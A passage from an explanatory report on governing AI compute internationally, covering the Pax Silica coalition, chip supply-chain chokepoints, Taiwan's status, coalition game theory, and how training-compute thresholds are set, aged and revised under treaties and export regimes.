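| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | General cooperation on AI supply chains and investment security |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and policies that favour growth |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | A shared framework for identifying and protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure |

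The San Francisco signatories called for stronger enforcement of national policies to protect two kinds of assets. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups, which would cover pro-innovation policies, AI adoption across the economy, supply chains, secure logistics and industrial hubs, and AI security and resilience.

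Pax Silica lacks the powers that a compute regime would need. It sets no compute threshold and has no system for collecting telemetry from chips or data centres. It cannot oblige members to punish anyone, and a member that ignores the declarations faces no agreed penalty.

The closest thing the coalition has to telemetry is the Silicon Highway, a planned American project that would start in Panama. It would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to verify shipments and pick out risky ones for inspection. That could help catch smuggled chips in transit, but it would not show how the chips were used after delivery. The State Department offered up to $50 million for the project in August. No recipient was publicly known by mid-November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

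Pax Silica is good evidence that a coalition can start and grow quickly. It more than tripled its membership in eight months, and its earliest members then agreed on a more detailed text without waiting for the rest, as supporters of coalitions would predict. It is much weaker evidence that a coalition would limit compute. Countries joined hoping for investment and access to American AI, and a compute limit would require them, above all the United States, to accept less of what they joined to get.

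Supporters can reply that a coalition needs shared lists of sensitive technology and officials who know each other before it can coordinate anything harder. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it as well placed for cooperation among a limited group of countries. The habits it builds could prove useful if governments later wanted limits, though so far governments have used those habits for other purposes.

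### Accountability

Without ratification, legislators may never vote on what their government has promised a coalition, and outsiders may struggle to find out what the coalition has done. In March 2026, for example, the State Department announced that it intended to support Pax Silica by putting $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Eight months later, Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

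People affected by a project may also have had no part in the agreement behind it. In the Philippines, tens of thousands protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

Defenders of coalitions reply that national governments remain accountable to their voters. A coalition cannot spend public money or open a data centre on its own authority. The US Senate's appropriations committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, and Filipinos can press their own government over the hub. If a coalition compute limit took the form of an export regulation, affected companies could also challenge it in national courts, as far as national law allowed. An international commission with legal immunity might be harder to sue.

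This reply works better for citizens of member states than for anyone else. If a company in a non-member country lost its chip supply, it could lobby its own government, but that government would have no seat in the coalition. Voters in member states might also struggle to tell whether their ministers had chosen a policy or accepted one from Washington. A coalition could reduce both problems by publishing its decisions and reasons and reporting regularly to members' parliaments. These steps would not require a treaty, but the Pax Silica Declaration does not commit members to them.

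### Company influence

At Évian, executives of the companies that would have to follow the rules proposed how to write them. In the Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, criticises the proposal as self-serving, because common standards would spare the companies from differing national rules. Industry standards usually settle technical questions, such as how AI agents communicate, and seldom deal with a technology's effects on the public. Wheeler thinks that if governments accepted only technical standards, they would appear to hold companies to account without doing so.

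Wheeler nevertheless wants the G7 to accept the offer, with two changes. Civil society and governments should help write the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and the standards should be enforceable. He wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they give others fair access to models and computing power, and to be backed by audits.

His examples support the case for coalitions. The Financial Action Task Force has no founding treaty, yet countries that fall short of its standards risk being blacklisted, which harms their access to finance. Basel III, the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis, takes effect through national banking regulators. Neither needed a commission with its own power to punish. A compute coalition could work similarly, with chip-exporting countries refusing licences for sales to buyers in countries that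 failed its standards.

Bank regulators, however, had their own supervisory powers and data before they negotiated Basel III, whereas compute rules still rely on developers' own figures. Companies' advice would therefore have more influence in a compute coalition, and including civil society representatives would not correct that unless they could see the underlying data. A treaty commission would lack the same information at first, although it could have a legal right to demand more.

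Keeping chips from Chinese developers may serve the security of democracies, as Amodei argues, but it also holds back competitors of Anthropic, the company he runs. His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason for governments to decide separately whether a measure reduces danger or mainly protects a market, and to be especially careful with standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet.

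### The states left out

A coalition that picks its members leaves most countries without a voice in rules that affect them. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calls the San Francisco group "an exclusive small circle". Bitter, who is more sympathetic to the G7's efforts, also thinks leaving out China casts doubt on their claim to universal legitimacy.

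Defenders answer that a coalition can start small and still admit new members, as Pax Silica's growth shows. O'Keefe would also make sharing benefits with poorer countries one of the coalition's main commitments. A G7-plus treaty would exclude most of the world too, at least at first, but it could give every state that met its published conditions a right to join, whereas a coalition's members can decline to invite a state.

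How much this matters depends on what a country has to offer. India, Singapore and the UAE objected when the AI Diffusion Framework placed them in its second tier, which would have kept them behind the leading edge of AI. All three are now in Pax Silica's inner group of ten. India has engineers, Singapore is a major trading hub, and the UAE has energy and capital. A country with none of these would have much less to bargain with, and Pax Silica's founding declaration promises access only to "trusted partners".

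## Which states must take part

A country matters to a compute regime if it hosts large training runs or can cut off the supply of chips. G7 membership is a poor indicator of either.

### Who holds the chokepoints

Making an AI chip depends on several firms in different countries. One company designs the circuits, and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, prints them onto silicon using lithography machines, which project fine patterns with light. The processor is then placed beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it running. If one firm dominates any of these stages, its home government can hold up production by refusing export licences.

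American companies dominate AI chip design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the five largest designers in *AI Chip Sales*, and only Huawei is not American.

ASML's monopoly on leading-edge lithography machines gives the Netherlands control of a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Some essential parts of the machines come from Germany and the United States, so the US government has influence over the company too. Japan makes other important chipmaking equipment, which is why the Biden administration wanted its help in 2022.

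TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The company also has plants abroad, but Taiwan's government does not let it move its most advanced processes overseas, as Feifei Hung notes in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

Two South Korean firms make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

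| Chokepoint | Held mainly by | In the G7? | Position in Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Yes | Leads it |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | No, though the EU takes part | Signed in June 2026 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | No | Takes part without signing |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | No, but a partner country at Évian | Founding signatory |

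The Netherlands held back from Pax Silica at first, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ten partners that joined at the June summit.

The states that a G7-plus body would add therefore matter more than most G7 members. Britain, France, Italy and Canada could all stay out without opening a gap at any of these four stages, but losing the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea would open one. The 2025 proposal to add Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain to the G7 would still leave out the Netherlands and Taiwan.

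### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* draws on customs records to estimate that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Tanner and colleagues report that a UN scientific panel, which looked only at the 500 largest AI supercomputers, put the American share of their computing power at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

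By the customs-based estimate, a body that included the United States but not China would cover at least 72% of recent AI compute. A body without either country would cover at most 18%, even if every other country joined.

American law might also reach chips outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from cloud companies, so rules for a few large American owners would cover much of what the leading developers use.

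### Taiwan

Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it can hardly join an ordinary treaty body. In a 2014 letter to Congress, the White House said that Taiwan's political status keeps it from formally joining multilateral nonproliferation treaties. Taiwan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, before it lost its UN seat to Beijing. It has said it will keep to the treaty, and the United States regards Taiwan as bound by it.

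Taiwan would also find it difficult to join the IAEA. The agency's Statute refers to members as "states", though it does not require them to belong to the UN, and the 35-member Board of Governors would have to recommend Taiwan's admission, according to Defense One's *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020).

Treaty drafters can get around this problem. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy, and Taiwan joined under that wording in January 2002, weeks after China. A compute treaty could copy the clause. But China accepted the arrangement when it was joining the WTO itself. Governments that gave Taiwan a seat in a new security body would have to expect retaliation from Beijing.

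A treaty body can also work with Taiwan without admitting it. Taiwan ceased to be a member of the IAEA more than fifty years ago, but the agency has continued to apply safeguards there. The legal basis is an agreement that the agency signed with the United States and the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, on 6 December 1971. It appears in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (INFCIRC/158, 1972).

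Taiwan promised not to use nuclear material or equipment for any military purpose while it was on the IAEA's inventory. Taiwan and the United States had to report American shipments jointly, normally within two weeks of arrival. Plutonium produced with listed equipment also went on the inventory, and if the parties disagreed about the amount, the IAEA's calculation applied until they agreed. The agency could send inspectors and report violations.

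The United States suspended its own right to apply safeguards to anything on Taiwan's inventory. If the IAEA could no longer apply safeguards, the items would come off the inventory, and the agency could give the United States the information it needed to take over.

The agreement was signed just in time, because the IAEA's Board recognised Beijing as the representative of China later that month. The Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972) says that the agency's lawyers considered the earlier agreements with Taiwan valid unless the Board decided otherwise. It also says that the secretariat delayed circulating the text until after a Board meeting so that members would not debate it. Another Romanian document in the Wilson Center archive describes American and Canadian pressure to continue the inspections. The agency's Japanese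 legal director also supported them, arguing that stopping would endanger Japan's security.

The arrangement also outlasted American recognition of Taiwan, which ended in 1979, because a US law kept the agreement in force. In 1998, Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection measures through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA*, published by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The agency's 2025 safeguards report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, counts 191 states with agreements in force and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote.

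A compute commission could use a similar three-way agreement to inspect Taiwanese chip plants and collect data from them. But Taiwan would still have no vote, and it might well refuse to enforce thresholds it had no part in setting. It has much more bargaining power than it did in 1971, when it relied on nuclear supplies from abroad, because the rest of the world now relies on its chips.

A coalition can include Taiwan more easily than a treaty body can. On 27 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the first governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration, Taiwan and the United States issued a joint statement endorsing its principles. They also agreed to deepen their economic cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories", according to Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service. The two sides' representative offices, which stand in for embassies, signed the statement (Hammond-Chambers,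 *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*). In June, a Taiwanese deputy minister attended the Pax Silica summit as a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

The statement covers supply-chain security, drone parts, economic coercion, work in third countries and tax barriers to investment. It gives Taiwan a place in the coalition's work, but endorsing the declaration's principles does not commit Taiwan to compute limits, because the declaration sets none.

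### Why a state would join

The necessary states also need a reason to take part. If one country's restraint makes every country safer, each would prefer to leave the restraint to others. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

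Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains its AI training loses 3.5, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would do this alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If *k* states restrain themselves together, each member's net gain is *k* − 3.5. An agreement therefore needs at least four members to be worth having, since three would lose 0.5 each while four would gain 0.5 each.

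The group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would leave too, and the first would lose its gain of 0.5. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4 as an outsider without contributing and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member. If all ten took part, each would get 6.5, much more than any state gets when only four do, but any one of them could then get 9 by leaving.

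Whenever at least four other states are restraining themselves, a state gains 2.5 by staying out, because it saves 3.5 but gives up a benefit of 1. If exclusion lowers an outsider's payoff by more than 2.5, the outsider does better by joining, and all ten states can gain by taking part. With a penalty of 3, for example, a state that left the group of ten would get 9 − 3 = 6, less than the 6.5 it had as a member.

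William Nordhaus applied this idea to carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, without penalties, only coalitions that did very little were stable, but small tariffs could sustain a large club that cut emissions substantially. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" follows the same logic, but members get access to chips and AI services instead of lower tariffs.

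Several of the assumptions do not apply to AI compute. Any country with a large market can charge a tariff, but only the few states that hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain can withhold chips. Four states without a chokepoint would have no penalty to impose, so the order in which states join matters.

The states are also not identical. If the ten units of restraint in the example were divided in proportion to compute, the United States would have to provide 7.2 of them. At 3.5 per unit, it would give up 25.2 and gain only 10, even if every country took part. It would also be the hardest member to punish, since its companies design most of the chips. The United States would join only if it valued the reduction in danger much more than the others did, or if they offered it something in return.

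Withholding chips is also more expensive than charging a tariff, because a tariff raises revenue for the government while an export ban costs the exporter sales. Opponents of chip controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the controls shut American firms out of a huge market and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

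Excluded countries can retaliate too. Nordhaus wanted trade law to forbid retaliation against club tariffs, but no such rule protects chip controls. China has its own chokepoint in rare earths and other critical minerals, and it has restricted their export before. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo warns that every new control invites a response and harms companies and allies on both sides.

Finally, exclusion works only if the excluded government wants what it is being denied. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. None had reportedly arrived by May 2026, because Beijing restricted purchases, although CSIS notes that Washington had reportedly issued some licences. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent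 says* (2026).

Lizzi Lee explains in the DigiChina forum that leading Chinese AI companies want the chips, but security officials fear depending on them. In the model's terms, the companies might therefore lose more than 2.5 from exclusion, while their government counts the loss as much smaller. Chips would be a better incentive for countries such as India or the UAE, which have shown they want access to American technology.

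### With or without China

Some supporters of compute limits think they would be useless without China. If American developers stopped at a threshold and Chinese ones did not, frontier development would move to a country whose data centres the members could not inspect. CSIS measures the American lead in frontier models in months, so even a short one-sided pause could erase it. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A country outside a compute regime might gain a military advantage over the members as well as adding to the shared risk, as a country outside a climate club adds to everyone's warming. The climate models leave out this kind of rivalry.

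Others think control of the supply chain makes Chinese consent unnecessary at first. China cannot yet replace the chips it is denied. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and expects its chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. CFR's earlier *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projected a fall to 2% in 2027, even though it assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate.

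Memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. South Korea's export policy is therefore almost as important as Taiwan's. This leverage may not last, because HBM is made from DRAM and the Chinese firm CXMT is gaining ground there. Its share of the overall DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

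Which side is right depends largely on how low the limit is. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies own about 5% of that, they have roughly 850,000. Assuming chips run at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, finishing a training run of a given size in a month would take the following number of H100-equivalents.

| Size of training run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of Chinese-owned compute |
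|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 100,000 | about 11% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000,000 | more than all of it |

This calculation is rough because China's chips belong to many companies, which also need them to serve customers, and because a developer could use fewer chips for longer. Still, stopping new deliveries would not keep Chinese companies below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in EU law, because they already have far more chips than they need for a training run of that size. Supply controls could make runs of 10²⁷ FLOP very difficult. A coalition without China might therefore slow the largest projects, but the much lower limits in MIRI's draft treaty would need Chinese consent.

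The US and Chinese governments talk about AI, but not about limiting compute. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, chip export controls did not come up, according to the US trade representative, whom CSIS cites. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

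Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved when AI contributes to military decisions, Bessent told CNBC. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including rented chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

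China has reasons to cooperate on safety. Lee notes that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, made Beijing worry that American firms could develop such tools and keep them from China while Chinese networks remained vulnerable. That worry could lead to rules on cyberattacks and crisis communication. But a government that thinks it is behind has less reason to accept a cap on its training runs, especially if the cap would preserve the American lead.

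An institution that starts without China may also find it harder to bring China in later. Chinese state media already call the San Francisco group an exclusive circle. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the last day of the Évian summit, where G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners", China's foreign minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join WAICO. Countries that the G7-plus left out could turn to WAICO for cheap models and training, but they would find it much harder to get large numbers of advanced chips there, because China does not have enough for itself.

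## Who sets and revises the thresholds

Whether a compute regime can do without China depends largely on how low it sets its threshold, and any threshold soon becomes outdated. Developers keep learning to get more out of each operation, so a threshold that ministers chose carefully may miss dangerous models two years later. An institution that needs years to change its threshold soon loses control over which models it regulates.

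### Counting a training run

A developer can estimate the compute for a planned training run from two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it will train on. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

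An inspector can estimate a run's compute from outside by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. If a developer declared a much smaller run than its chips could have carried out, the inspector could ask what else the chips were used for.

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers, and running the finished model also takes compute. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count these later stages.

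### The thresholds in law

Most legal thresholds apply to training runs, while US export controls apply to chips.

| Law | Threshold | Main effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP per model | Testing, security and incident reporting | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations per model | Published safety information and incident reporting | State legislature |
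| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | 10²⁶ operations per model | Similar to California's | State legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP per model | Risk assessment and management | Government, by decree |
| US export controls, as revised in 2023 | Performance score of 4,800 per chip | Licence for export to China and some other countries | Commerce Department |

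The EU and California both count reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning towards the total, but not the compute customers use to run the finished model.

The US scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. A chip threshold doesn't cap the size of a training run, because a buyer can use a larger number of weaker chips, though at greater cost.

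A cluster threshold limits how fast a training run can go. President Biden's revoked order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, and a cluster running at 40% of that speed would take about a month to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. That rule would cover a cluster of about 400 H100s, but its purpose is to save energy.

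### Why thresholds age

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, developers will need only a twenty-seventh of the original amount after three years. An unchanged threshold would then be 27 times too high.

The threefold figure is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was five to fourteen months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall about 150-fold at the fast end of that range and about sixfold at the slow end.

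Improvements after pretraining add to that. Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and giving models tools. Most of them improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The last column of the table adds one fivefold gain of this kind.

| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Limit too high after three years | With a fivefold gain after pretraining |
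|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6 times | 30 times |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 23 times | 113 times |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 147 times | 735 times |

On the middle estimate, an ability that required 10²⁶ FLOP when the threshold was set would require less than 10²⁴ three years later. These figures are rough because post-training gains vary widely between tasks and the estimate of the yearly fall in required compute predates today's reasoning models.

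Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the 10²⁶ thresholds are already too high to cover many leading models. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even counting reinforcement learning. Models at or below that level fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

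According to the post, this is bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month still takes about 100,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide, so monitoring at this scale remains possible. But a limit meant to stop today's frontier abilities from spreading would have to be lower than 10²⁶ FLOP and keep falling.

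A threshold meant to single out only the few most advanced models becomes too low as ordinary developers acquire more compute, so regulators have to keep raising it. US export controls on computers had the same problem. In 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without an individual licence. By 2002 the government had raised the limit 27-fold, to 190,000, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

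Revising a threshold is therefore partly a political decision. A government concerned about a fixed level of danger will want to lower the threshold, while one that wants to spare smaller developers or sell more chips will want to raise it. Technical staff can estimate how quickly algorithms improve, but they can't settle that disagreement.

### Ways to change the number

Amending a treaty in the ordinary way is slow. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so a compute treaty could end up with different limits for different members. The IAEA Statute avoids this by binding every member once two-thirds have accepted an amendment, but that can take decades. In 1999, members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's Board of Governors, and it had still not taken effect more than twenty-five years later.

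The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, has a faster procedure for changing its numbers, called adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, without national ratification.

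The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have adopted their adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably discouraged countries from holding out.

Adjustment works only for chemicals that the protocol already covers. To add a new group, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. A compute treaty with the same rules could lower its limit from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by adjustment. It would need an amendment to start counting the compute used to run models, unless the original treaty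 provided for this.

A Montreal-style adjustment would take about a year from proposal to effect. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen almost threefold, on the middle estimate. Negotiators could allow for this by setting each new limit at a third of the level they thought necessary. They could also write into the treaty a yearly reduction that would apply unless the parties voted to stop it. States that wanted to keep the old limit would then have to win a majority instead of blocking one. The Montreal Protocol had a schedule of reductions from the start, although the parties did not need it to keep up with falling costs.

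The voting rule would be hard to negotiate. Under the original Montreal rule, the countries in favour of an adjustment also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. An equivalent rule for compute would let the United States block any change on its own, since it hosts about 72% of the compute added since 2022. Without such a rule, the United States might not ratify. Agreement on ozone was also easier because industry found substitutes for CFCs and no government lost a military advantage by giving them up.

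Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the Director-General could change the thresholds much faster in an emergency, though any change would be temporary and open to a veto. The draft also addresses why thresholds become outdated, by banning research that would make AI training substantially more efficient. If the ban worked, the limits would need fewer revisions. But inspectors couldn't verify it by counting chips, so the parties would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which would make the ban considerably more intrusive than a limit on training runs.

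MIRI's proposed ban also starts with a low threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. A low limit gives the parties some margin if they are slow to revise it, but it also forbids models that are already in everyday use.

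Individual jurisdictions can sometimes act faster than any treaty body. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The US Commerce Department can put an export rule into effect the day it is published, without public comment, and has often changed its chip rules at short notice. California is slower because its legislature must pass a bill to update the definitions in SB 53, though the state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year from 2027.

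Proposals also differ on how often to revise the thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the parties to a compute treaty to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. An annual conference couldn't revise them that often without delegating the decision. A ten-member coalition would also find it difficult, since each change would require ten national procedures and developers could operate in the slowest country until it acted.

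### A line that stayed put

The Missile Technology Control Regime is the closest precedent for a numerical limit set by the G7 itself. In 1987 the seven governments agreed to be especially strict about exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was about the shortest that would matter strategically in a compact region. Each member licenses its own exports, with a strong presumption against approving anything above the limit.

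The threshold has not changed since 1987, although the regime has grown to 35 members. In 1993 the members extended their controls to missiles that could deliver lighter chemical or biological weapons over the same distance. Arms makers designed products to stay just below the threshold. India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometres, and extended it after India joined the regime in 2016.

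This record shows that a coalition can maintain a common threshold for decades without a treaty. However, a compute threshold would fail if it stayed unchanged, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a more capable model every year, whereas a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is about as dangerous now as it was in 1987.

The regime's members have struggled to revise the rules as drone technology has changed. The regime treats a large drone above the threshold like a ballistic missile, even if it is a slow, reusable surveillance aircraft. The United States wanted looser treatment for slower drones but could not get the consensus it needed. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports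 of advanced drones like exports of crewed military aircraft.

The United States thus quickly revised the rule for itself, while the common text stayed the same. A member of a compute coalition could do the same. If it wanted to permit larger training runs, it might decide that reinforcement learning does not count as training and leave the official threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP unchanged.

### When one member blocks

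The Wassenaar Arrangement is meant to revise its lists every year. Experts from its 42 member states discuss technical changes, and the members approve them at a plenary meeting in December. Governments then write the changes into their own export rules. Every decision requires consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many proposed additions to the lists, although some smaller technical changes have gone through. Other members responded by adopting the controls themselves. Spain introduced controls on quantum computers in 2023, and France, the United Kingdom and Canada followed in 2024. In September 2024, the United States added controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent rules. The EU added such items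 to its common list in November 2025.

Here a like-minded coalition worked as supporters of the approach say it should. Russia could block the joint decision but could not prevent the controls. Even so, the American rule came more than two years after the invasion. That is longer than the NPT took to enter into force and about twice as long as a Montreal-style adjustment takes. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen roughly tenfold.

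Several of these states set the same threshold for quantum computers, starting at 34 qubits, the basic units of such machines, with error rates below a certain level. Officials had agreed on that figure in confidential talks, and when New Scientist asked in 2024 why they had chosen it, governments would not disclose the scientific reasoning. A compute coalition could easily do the same, and a company whose model fell just above the threshold would then have no way to check whether it made sense.

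### Whether compute is the right measure

Revising thresholds faster helps little if they measure the wrong quantity. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring what a model has learned instead of how much computing it took. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on successive limits, with safeguards in place before each increase.

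At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's models have improved from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8.

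Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

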